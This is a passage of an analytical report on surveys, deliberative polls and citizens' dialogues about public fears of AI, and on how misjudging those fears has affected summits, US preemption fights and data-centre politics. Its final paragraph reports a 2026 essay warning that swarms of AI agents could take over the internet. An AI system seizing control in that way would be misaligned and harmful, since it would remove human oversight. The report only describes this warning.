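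The theory has two further problems as an explanation of the Ipsos and Pew results. Second Raven found 50% agreement and 20% disagreement, so it didn't reproduce the even split it set out to explain. And if the theory is right, Pew's phrase "in daily life" should make people think of their own experience and answer more positively. A simpler explanation, as with Pew's and Gallup's international surveys, is that people can like AI and still worry about it.

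### Interviews with AI users

The largest collection of open answers comes from people who already use AI. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude then sorted their concerns into categories, and one person's concerns could fall into several. The most common were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Existential risk concerned 6.7%, fewer than the 11.7% who complained that AI was too restricted.

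The interviewer asked people what they would want from AI if they had a magic wand, then whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", rather than asking what they feared. Someone who had just wished for a reliable assistant would naturally mention unreliable ones. The results also depend on how the answers were sorted. Anthropic put worries about AI making decisions without oversight under autonomy, and uncontrollable AI under existential risk, though a respondent might see little difference. The figure for unreliability rose from 27% to 37% when Claude searched each full interview for complaints about it.

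At about the same time, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that 64% worried about AI causing job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. These figures are much higher than those from the interviews, partly because respondents saw a list of 20 harms and Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". At least a quarter of respondents worried about every harm on the list.

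Claude's users aren't representative of the public, because they chose to use Claude and kept using it. Anthropic acknowledges this, and 67% of those it interviewed were positive about AI. Adding a few points to every fear wouldn't correct for the difference, because people who use AI worry less about some things and more about others. In the public survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI. But in YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

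Answers can depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. Kestin and Soares compare three groups' responses to the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. At a 2026 Harvard event for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 93% of the 89 people analysed agreed before the talk began.

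### Are these real opinions?

Some evidence supports the objection that most people have no opinion on AI and extinction until a pollster asks, and then make one up. YouGov's respondents were more concerned about particular causes of extinction than about extinction itself, and nearly a fifth chose "don't know" on AI's benefits when that option was offered. Otto of the Existential Risk Observatory admits that some participants don't take its questions seriously and that some answers are contradictory.

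The results are surprisingly stable when the questions change. YouGov's first poll on AI ending humanity, of 20,810 adults, asked about it after two other questions, including one about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After critics objected, YouGov moved the pause question to later in the survey, dropped the other question, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% were concerned. Rethink Priorities' open question in Britain produced much the same order of threats as YouGov's list.

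Stable totals don't prove that individuals have stable opinions. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, every poll would find about 50%. But coin tosses can't explain why concern differs between threats, and those differences limit how many people could be answering at random. If a share *r* of YouGov's respondents tossed a coin on each threat, half of them would say they were concerned, so total concern about every threat would be at least *r*/2. Only 25% were concerned about an alien invasion, so *r* can't be more than 50%. Even at that limit, coin tossers would account for 25 of the 46 percentage points of concern about AI. The other 21 would come from the half who answered sincerely, 42% of whom would be concerned.

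Answers also change in response to events. The share of Americans naming AI in the Observatory's open question rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% three years later and 34% in 2026. In Britain, the share picking AI as a likely cause of extinction rose from 5% in 2016 to 17% in 2023 (YouGov, 2023). The Observatory's latest rise is larger than chance would explain with 300 people, though the kind of people who use Prolific may have changed.

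Survey answers about AI probably show which dangers people find plausible and whether that is changing. They are much weaker evidence of how many people hold a settled belief. To measure that, pollsters would need to ask the same people again a few weeks later and count how many gave the same answer. Deliberative polls measure how answers change after discussion.

### A test for any poll

Five questions will catch most misuses of a poll about what people fear.

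1. Did people rate a worry, predict an event, choose from a list or answer in their own words?
2. Which answers add up to the headline figure, and what did everyone else say?
3. What did the pollster mention first, and what else could people choose?
4. Who answered, and how did the pollster find them?
5. Has anyone found something similar with different wording, or the same wording at another time? (Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on AI are rare.)

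The 53% figure behind the headline "Most Americans Fear AI Extinction" measures a prediction, not fear. It includes people who said "somewhat likely", and respondents didn't have to compare AI with any other danger. The sample was weighted to represent the country, which makes the result more credible, but another pollster found 27% with a similar question. An accurate headline would be "Half of Americans, when asked, say AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity".

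## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

The deficit model implies that people who learn more about AI will fear it less. Deliberative polls are the best test of this so far, and their results are mixed. After a weekend of learning and discussion, people tended to be more positive about AI in general, but they were also more likely to believe that chatbots are biased and raise privacy problems.

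### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s. Democracy Technologies reports that organisers have used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and that it played a role in changes to Mongolia's constitution. In October 2023 the lab and Meta held a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024), by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, describes the poll's six steps.

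1. YouGov surveyed about 4,000 people in each country and asked whether they would like to take part in online discussions. About a third said yes.
2. The organisers invited nearly three quarters of these volunteers. The rest formed a control group, which only answered the surveys.
3. Participants received written and video briefings with arguments for and against 38 policy proposals. An advisory committee had checked the briefings.
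4. They discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was uncivil.
5. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who held competing views.
6. Participants and the control group answered the survey again.

Ideally, the people in step 1 are a random sample of the population. YouGov's panels are opt-in, so this forum relied on weighting instead.

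The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the forum. For example, participants rated a proposal that chatbots should use people's past conversations even without informing them, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The American participants' average fell from 5.11 to 4.15, but the control group's also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. The estimated effect of the forum is the difference between the two changes:

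(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.59

More than a third of the participants' change would therefore probably have happened anyway. Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of the four countries. Of the 144 results, 30 were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. The forum clearly changed some opinions, but most changed very little.

A citizens' assembly, or a smaller citizens' jury, also brings ordinary people together to question experts and discuss an issue, but its members write joint recommendations. Participants in a deliberative poll answer separately and aren't asked to agree. Joint recommendations are useful evidence of what a varied group can accept, but they don't show whether anyone became less afraid unless someone also surveyed the members before and after.

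### Which worries grew and which shrank

Participants in the 2023 forum said whether they agreed with eight statements about chatbots, five of which described problems. The table gives the percentage who agreed before and after.

| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots replicate biases in their training data | 48 → 51 | 56 → 60 | 53 → 64 | 57 → 69 |
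| They raise concerns about privacy and data security | 64 → 66 | 59 → 69 | 66 → 74 | 71 → 73 |
| They may misinterpret questions or give wrong answers | 52 → 50 | 73 → 78 | 66 → 69 | 74 → 74 |
| They increase the spread of fake news | 41 → 32 | 57 → 58 | 44 → 43 | 50 → 50 |
| Students will lose their ability to think critically | 60 → 53 | 61 → 59 | 69 → 65 | 63 → 62 |

Agreement about bias and privacy grew in all four countries. Worry about students fell in all four, though by less than a point in the United States. Worry about fake news fell noticeably only in Brazil.

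Every change in the table that Chang and colleagues mark as statistically significant is an increase. But the marks are puzzling, since Brazil's three-point rise on bias is marked and the American rise of 12 points is not. The researchers also compare participants with the control group only on the policy proposals, so some of these changes might have happened without the forum. And agreeing that chatbots replicate biases isn't quite the same as fearing them, since a participant may have just learned a fact from the briefing.

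The two largest falls in worry were in Brazil, where people learned least. On the survey's five factual questions about chatbots, the share of correct answers rose by an average of only four points in Brazil, compared with nine or ten in Spain and the United States and 11 in Germany. If information calms people, worry should have fallen most where people learned most. Four national averages are too few to be conclusive, but they don't support the deficit model.

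The deficit model fits people's overall view of AI better. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares the share of participants in three rounds of the Meta forums who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 78% | 82% |
| 2023 | Spain | 66% | 75% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | United States | 50% | 54% |
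| 2024 | Nigeria | 77% | 89% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76% | 88% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 76% | 84% |
| 2024 | India | 71% | 83% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 63% | 64% |
| 2025 | United States | 38% | 47% |

The share rose every time, which is unlikely to be luck. Some of the increase may come from people who previously had no opinion, though. The 2025 forum, on wearable AI devices, shows how this can happen. Support for AI glasses that decide what to record but ask permission first rose from 41.3% to 46.0%, while "don't know" and missing answers fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. Among people who gave an opinion, support hardly changed:

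Before: 41.3 / (100 − 14.9) = 48.5%

After: 46.0 / (100 − 4.4) = 48.1%

The table of positive views does not show how many people had no opinion. A similar fall in that number could explain the four-point rises in 2023 and part of the larger ones.

Participants also gained experience with AI. In 2023, the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points during the forum. Kyle, who thought that fear turns to exhilaration with use, could reasonably argue that this experience, rather than the information provided, explains some of the change in participants' views. A deliberative poll changes several things at once, and to separate their effects the organisers would need one group that only reads the briefing and another that only tries a chatbot.

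The increase was small compared with the change in American opinion between the 2023 and 2025 forums. American participants were less positive after deliberating in 2025 (47%) than a different group had been before deliberating in 2023 (50%).

### Support with conditions

In 2023, participants' support for chatbots that remember past conversations depended heavily on the conditions. These are the shares in favour after deliberation.

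| A chatbot may use past conversations if | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the user is not informed | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| the user is informed | 78% | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |

Telling users about chatbot memory raised support for it by 40 to 50 points. Deliberation changed support for the "informed" version much less, from a fall of three points in Germany to a rise of 11 in Spain. A company that wanted people to accept chatbot memory would therefore gain far more by telling them about it than by teaching them about AI. This fits poorly with the deficit model, since most people objected to how the company might treat them, and learning more raised opposition to memory without the user's knowledge by 11 to 16 points in all four countries.

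The 2025 forum on wearable devices, which had 319 American participants, produced the same combination of a warmer view of AI and firmer limits.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to AI glasses that constantly process the surroundings and decide for themselves when to record | 55% | 73% |
| In favour of users controlling when the glasses process and record | 73% | 86% |
| In favour of workplaces and schools deciding how people use them there | 63% | 80% |
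| In favour of having no rules on their use in public | 36% | 24% |

Participants worried that the glasses would invade bystanders' privacy and leak sensitive information. They made exceptions, such as for people with disabilities who need the glasses to interpret their surroundings. The lab's report compares participants with a control group only before the event, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to deliberation.

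The 2024 forum covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, and involved 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that fewer participants found proactive agents intrusive after deliberating. Fewer also believed that AI would make people less lonely, though in 2023 that belief had grown in Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants wanted to choose actively what an agent remembers, and they were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without making this clear.

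In November 2025 the lab held another forum on agents with six companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants from India and the United States favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives much the same account. Neither summary includes percentages, so neither shows how much the safeguards mattered.

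### Dialogues that write principles

In Britain, most exercises of this kind are "public dialogues", which resemble assemblies more than deliberative polls. One of the most recent ran from November 2025 to May 2026 and involved almost 100 residents of Cambridgeshire. The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam (2026), reports that the residents first wrote principles for the use of AI in local government. Several months later, they returned to examine six AI projects and question the researchers building them.

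The residents were comfortable with AI doing repetitive work such as digitising hand-drawn planning maps, but more cautious about systems that affected vulnerable people or made consequential decisions. According to ai@cam, they kept asking what problem a project solved, whether residents would notice any difference, and whether something simpler would work. A poll that asks how worried people are about AI can't record the view that a council doesn't need it.

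Parents and pupils also raised profit sharing, a subject that polls on AI seldom cover. Connected by Data's *What do public attitudes to AI in education teach us about technology* (2024) describes the workshops on AI in schools where they discussed it, which the British government commissioned and which involved 72 parents and 36 pupils. We would expect such a discussion if the public is hostile because people expect companies to take advantage of them, as Amodei suggests, but not if the hostility comes from science fiction.

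The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) asked people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton what "public good" means in relation to AI. It concluded that some assumptions behind British policy and AI research differ from what the public expects. This comes closer to showing a perception gap than most evidence on AI does, though the institute didn't ask officials to estimate public opinion.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs online dialogues in which people answer questions and vote on one another's ideas. In the ninth round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The organization says this is not a nationally representative poll, so the figure can't be compared directly with those from Pew or Gallup. Still, it suggests that not everyone dreads handing power to AI.

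### Who sets the questions

Meta sets the agenda of its forums and says that it develops the briefing materials with Stanford's lab and other outside experts. It also chose the four countries in 2023. An advisory committee and opposing experts make it harder to include one-sided information, but they can't fully correct for questions left off the agenda.

One of the eight statements from 2023 was that chatbots save companies time and resources by automating tasks, and agreement with it rose to between 75% and 84% outside Brazil. No statement said that automation puts people out of work, and none mentioned human extinction. Participants still brought up job displacement as a risk, according to Chang and colleagues, but the forum didn't measure whether their worry about it changed. Taiwan's deliberative poll, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative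 Experiments* lists, also focused on a benefit of AI. Its topic was using AI to improve the integrity of information, while American pollsters usually ask about AI spreading falsehoods.

Questions can also come from legislation or the public. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing. According to a speech record from PDIS, a Taiwanese government innovation team, 1,000 Americans who had answered a survey helped set the agenda for a 2023 online forum with OpenAI.

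Letting participants choose the subject has a drawback, as DARE UK, a British research programme on sensitive data, found. In *A pilot public dialogue exploring views towards the development and use* (2026), organisers wanted to discuss AI trained on such data, but the conversation kept drifting to ChatGPT. They attribute this to media coverage and plan to keep the next dialogue more focused. That makes sense if they need advice on data, but the drift was also evidence that ChatGPT was on participants' minds.

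Participants can also feel pressure during the discussions. After the 2025 wearables forum, 87% of American participants found the event valuable, but 20% agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

### Who turns up

Of about 16,300 people whom YouGov interviewed for the 2023 forum, 5,476 were interested, 3,974 received an invitation and 1,545 took part, which is fewer than one in ten. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education and say that they are "generalizable to the general population", but there is good reason to doubt this. Before the event, 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Ten months later, Pew found that only about a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot. The questions may have differed a little, but people who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots are presumably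 more curious about them than most people.

Drawing the control group from the volunteers was sensible, because everyone in the comparison had expressed an interest, but the groups still differed. In Germany, they differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before any discussion, when chance would explain about two. One possible reason is that 81% of the German control group completed the second survey, while only 40% of those invited to the forum attended. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes their starting differences, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the forum.

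Self-selection matters particularly when studying fear, because people who find AI frightening or dull are less likely to accept the invitation, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to the briefing. The forums therefore show how information affects people who are willing to receive it, while an advertising campaign or a school lesson would also reach people who are not.

### Whether sponsors act on the results

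Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum's results guided features that tell users what its AI is doing, and helped persuade its designers to give AI agents a more neutral default. It also cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know. The figures support this, but participants preferred the version in which they could also delete their history. Meta mentions user controls only in general terms.

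Meta's account leaves out one of the clearest results, that between 73% and 78% of participants in each country wanted developers to train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance. A sponsor that reports on its own compliance can choose which findings to discuss, though the omission doesn't prove that Meta ignored this one.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has criticized the limits of this arrangement, even though the lab works with Meta. After press reports on Meta's internal AI guidelines, she wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that a small group of people often decides how AI behaves "behind closed doors". She argued that voluntary experiments aren't enough and that policymakers should create incentives for public deliberation.

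Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta have made some changes in response to criticism. The lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists more disclosure of how Meta uses the results, calls to report back to past participants, and support for independent researchers who will evaluate the data. The support for researchers seems the most useful, because outsiders could check results that Meta doesn't discuss.

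In a 2023 evidence review, the Ada Lovelace Institute noted doubts about whether governments are able or willing to take the results of such exercises seriously. The Cambridgeshire dialogue had more direct influence than most, because residents helped set the criteria for choosing projects and then commented on the chosen ones while the researchers could still change them. But the six projects were local, and it is much easier to give 100 people a say over a planning tool than over a national AI strategy.

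### Beside ordinary polls

Ordinary polls find widespread worry about jobs and about humans losing control of AI. People in the deliberative exercises talked mostly about consent, privacy, deleting their data and approving what an AI agent does. The organisers had mostly asked about these smaller concerns, so the difference does not show that information moved participants away from the larger fears.

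"Control" also means different things in the two kinds of survey. Some of the Americans who told AP-NORC that human control of AI was important may have been thinking of machines that nobody can switch off. In the forums, it usually meant something like confirming a payment. Results on regulation also need careful comparison, because people can want strict rules for companies but few for themselves. After deliberating, only 39% of Americans in the wearables forum wanted governments to decide how people use AI glasses in public, while Quinnipiac found overwhelming support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards.

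Findings from deliberations and surveys are more consistent on which uses of AI are acceptable. Participants in the deliberations judged AI one use at a time, and were cautious about medical and financial agents and about council systems that affect vulnerable people. Respondents to the British survey also judged each use separately and had similar concerns, worrying more about welfare decisions and mental health chatbots than about facial recognition in policing.

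Organisers would have to ask about job loss and extinction in both surveys, and publish the control group's answers, to find out whether information lowers the fears that dominate ordinary polls. Fear of job loss might well rise, because organisers of a balanced briefing in Britain would have to tell people that AI could affect about twice as many jobs as they think.

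## Effects on laws, summits and government plans

Misjudging the public's fears matters most if it changes what governments do. Showing that it has done so takes evidence of three things:

1. Decision-makers held a particular belief about what the public feared or wanted.
2. The belief was wrong at the time.
3. They would have acted differently if they had known the truth.

Suppose a senator votes for a law that 70% of her constituents oppose. If she did so only because she thought they supported it, the cause was misperception. If she knew they opposed it but cared more about investment, competition with China or her donors, the cause was indifference. If she knew but thought they were mistaken about the law's effects, the cause was disagreement. The vote is the same in all three cases, and politicians who follow their donors seldom say so.

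Experiments on American legislators give mixed evidence on the third condition. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a 2008 special session. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted, so not knowing constituents' opinions had been affecting votes.

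Kalla and Porter had less success in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020). They invited 2,346 legislators to look at a dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did so in one study and 2.3% in the other, and those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought. Perhaps politicians use polls that arrive just before a vote on an unfamiliar subject but ignore polls they have to look up. Adam Thal, another guest on the Niskanen Center podcast, found that politicians overestimated their constituents' money troubles, but that correcting the error didn't change the politicians' opinions.

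Slow action on AI is weak evidence that politicians misjudge public opinion. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, points out that American polls showed majority support for legalising marijuana years before politicians wrote it into law.

### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

The UK held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, the governments there agreed that the most advanced AI had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the main areas of risk. The UK government's objectives for the summit included safety measures for individual organisations and joint research on testing models.

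In that year's ONS poll, the British public's top three harms were disinformation, cybercrime and the misuse of personal data. The governments shared the first two concerns but had biotechnology instead of personal data. Most British adults also expected AI to lead to job losses. So the governments' priorities differed from the public's, but less than the word "catastrophic" suggests.

The first condition is the hard one to meet here. Ministers do not seem to have thought voters were preoccupied with catastrophe. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, said in a speech the week before the summit that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. He was acting on warnings from AI researchers and company leaders. The evidence on Bletchley therefore points to only a mild disagreement about priorities, since many people say they are concerned about catastrophe when pollsters ask.

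By the Paris summit in February 2025, governments had turned towards investment and adoption. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Yet public concern had held steady in the United States since 2023 and seemed to have risen in Britain. If beliefs about public opinion had driven the summits' agendas, those beliefs would have had to reverse within 15 months even though public opinion had not. A simpler explanation is that Washington and London had new governments and the French host wanted investment.

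The Delhi summit in February 2026 continued in this direction. In a revised draft of the declaration, the participants say that AI's promise depends on humanity sharing the benefits (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). India's state broadcaster described the aim as using AI for "economic growth and social good" (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The United States, China, 84 other countries and two international organisations endorsed the final text. They made no concrete commitments in it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Fortune (2026) also judged that the week brought a lot of investment but little that was binding.

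The Delhi summit's agenda matched public opinion better in some countries than in others. In Pew's survey, Indians were less worried about AI than most and unusually trusting of their own country to regulate it, so an optimistic summit suited the host fairly well. It suited Americans much less. But many participants hoped the summit would stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits, which is close to a fear people express in several countries. Because a summit of 86 countries can't match public opinion in all of them, any gap between its agenda and public opinion has to be measured country by country.

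Indifference is the most likely of the three explanations for the Paris and Delhi summits, meaning only that governments put growth ahead of their voters' worries. The evidence is circumstantial, because nobody has published what the negotiators thought their voters wanted.

### Britain's adoption plan

The British case is unusual because two ministers with different beliefs about public fear of AI ran the same policy. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aims to speed up AI adoption, and ministers have argued that people will use AI more if they trust it. Peter Kyle, who presented the plan, expected people to fear AI less as they used it, while his successor, Liz Kendall, attributed the fear to worries about jobs and about the benefits being shared unfairly.

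Kyle's remarks meet the first condition. It is less clear whether he was wrong, because the British surveys don't establish whether using AI makes people more optimistic. But being familiar with chatbots does little to address a fear about the whole economy. He was probably right about some people's nervousness but wrong to treat it as most of the problem.

The change of minister is a rough test of the third condition. If the policy had depended on Kyle's view of the public, it should have changed when Kendall, whose view was more accurate, took over, but she still wanted faster adoption. This is only one case, and a technology secretary can't drop a growth policy that the prime minister wants. Still, it suggests that beliefs about public fear had little effect on the government's goal.

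Beliefs about what the public fears could have had more effect on the methods governments use to encourage AI adoption. A minister who thinks people fear the unfamiliar will offer training, while one who thinks they fear unfair treatment will offer laws and a way to appeal a computer's decision. Most people in the Alan Turing Institute's survey wanted such protections. The evidence therefore shows disagreement over how much adoption matters, and possibly some misperception of what would make people trust AI.

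### American attempts to bar state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the provision, as did state attorneys general and legislators from both parties. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

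The vote matched public opinion. In a national poll Eichen and colleagues ran in April, 58% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI, including majorities of both parties. But other motives could also help explain the vote. Governors had their own reason to defend their states' powers, and senators who liked the moratorium had little reason to vote for it once it was certain to lose.

Polls about the moratorium itself need careful reading. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 70% of voters thought Congress should not stop states from regulating AI "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens". Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety, and its question included an argument for one side. A University of Maryland survey was fairer because it also presented the argument that regulation harms innovation. CISSM's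 *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents found that argument plausible, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic regulation proposals they considered.

Supporters of a ban kept trying after the 99–1 defeat:

- **November 2025.** Republicans considered adding a ban to the annual defence bill, which the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted to oppose. A press release reposted by the blog RCN America Virginia (2025) describes a poll in which 57% of Americans opposed this move and 19% supported it.
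- **December 2025.** Trump signed an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws.
- **March 2026.** The White House sent Congress a framework that called for federal law to override state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026).
- **June 2026.** Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

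The White House probably no longer thought these bans were popular. *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) quotes a Trump adviser as saying that Republican governors were worried about a backlash. When governors met in Washington in February 2026, most of those who spoke to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column said that voters feared AI's effect on children and jobs and found it creepy.

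Niquette and Cook describe many other motives. Many analysts credited the AI boom with more than half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. The White House wanted to stay ahead of China, and several big technology companies had donated to Trump's inauguration, his new ballroom or both. A White House official also disagreed with the public about the facts, arguing that AI would help workers and not replace them. The evidence suggests a mixture of indifference and disagreement, but it can't show how much of each.

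It remains possible that officials knew voters disliked the bans but overestimated how much the race with China would persuade them to accept the bans. Slightly fewer than half of Americans consider that race a very important goal for AI policy, and nobody appears to have asked officials to estimate this share.

### What congressional aides want

A survey of congressional aides, who help draft federal laws, makes it less likely that the pressure for a ban came from them. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of the aides who responded wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules on AI, while 37% wanted federal rules only. Another 3% wanted state rules only, and 3% wanted rules set by presidential order. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (3 February 2026) puts the number of aides on Capitol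 Hill at about 12,000, but neither account gives the number who responded. The word "reasonable" also surely raised support for the combined option.

Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers (57.5% and 57% for the combination). HillFaith also describes support as consistent between men and women, but its own figures suggest otherwise. Among Republican women, 77% chose the combination. If women were half of the Republican respondents, the share among Republican men must have been:

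(57.5 − 0.5 × 77) / 0.5 = 38%

The survey asked aides only about their own preferences, so it does not measure a perception gap. An aide who favoured state laws and assumed most voters did too would have been right, though perhaps only because of false consensus.

Aides also doubted that Congress would pass a federal AI framework. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, 11% of respondents thought one was likely to pass before the current Congress ends.

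### Data centres

Underestimating opposition to data centres is the misperception most likely to have affected policy. Politicians in both parties had courted these projects for years. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, boasted in 2025 that Amazon's $20 billion plan was the largest private investment in the state's history. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the backlash had caught both the industry and the political establishment "flat-footed", and that they were arguing about who had failed to see it coming.

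Opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of data centre projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all earlier quarters since 2023 combined, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. That November, Democrats won races in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in which data centres had been an issue, and *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) suggested that the issue could matter in the 2026 midterms. A politician who thought in 2024 that voters would welcome a data centre may have been right, but that belief was much harder to defend by the end of 2025.

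The national case for AI, which focused on competition with China and the usefulness of chatbots, left out the kind of objections people raised in Lordstown, Ohio. A developer there wanted to build a $3.6 billion data centre, which would employ about 1,600 people during construction and 120 afterwards. Robert Bond, the council president, told Niquette and Cook that 120 jobs did not justify giving up so much industrial land. Richard Coe, a 78-year-old retiree, told the council that he could not afford higher electricity or water bills.

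Residents of Festus, Missouri, voted out four council members who had approved a $6 billion data centre a week earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima in May 2026. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres from the city by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column cited a June poll in August in which 27% of voters said they would support a data centre in their community, the lowest figure for any project listed, including a nuclear power plant.

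Some people in the industry misread the reasons for the opposition as well as its strength. One executive at a conference in Washington complained about "cave people" who oppose all development. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the public's poor opinion of AI on "doomers", anger left over from social media, and negative press coverage, though he also said that the company was working on energy costs. Ernest Popescu, whose company is developing a data centre in Indianapolis, acknowledged at the same conference "a disconnect between what we're saying and what is happening out there". Companies' explanations for the opposition shape their responses, which will be advertisements if they blame doomers and offers to pay for the power if they blame electricity bills.

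The third condition has better support in this case than in the others, because many politicians changed course when they saw how strong the opposition was. Shapiro signed an order with strict new requirements for developers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, moved to restrict data centres in rural areas and end their tax breaks. In New York, Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a pledge to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects need.

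These reversals could mean that politicians had misjudged voters. They could also have a simpler explanation, which is that politicians judged voters correctly and opinion then changed very fast. Gregory Ferenstein, who ran a poll with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, said that he had never seen a backlash intensify so quickly. A record of what companies and parties expected in 2024 and 2025, such as internal polls or memos, would settle the question. Even without one, at least some executives and party strategists probably misjudged opinion in the second half of 2025 and early 2026, because the signs were public by then and they were still surprised.

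Some politicians did not give way. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that Janet Mills, the Democratic governor of Maine, vetoed a moratorium that legislators had passed. Trump admitted in August that data centres "could use a little public relations help", then said he would want one if he were a mayor. He knew about the opposition but disagreed with it, though donors and growth may also have influenced him.

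### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies, the president and the public each took a different position on how fast AI should develop. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay warning that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Amodei asked companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Satya Nadella signalled agreement.

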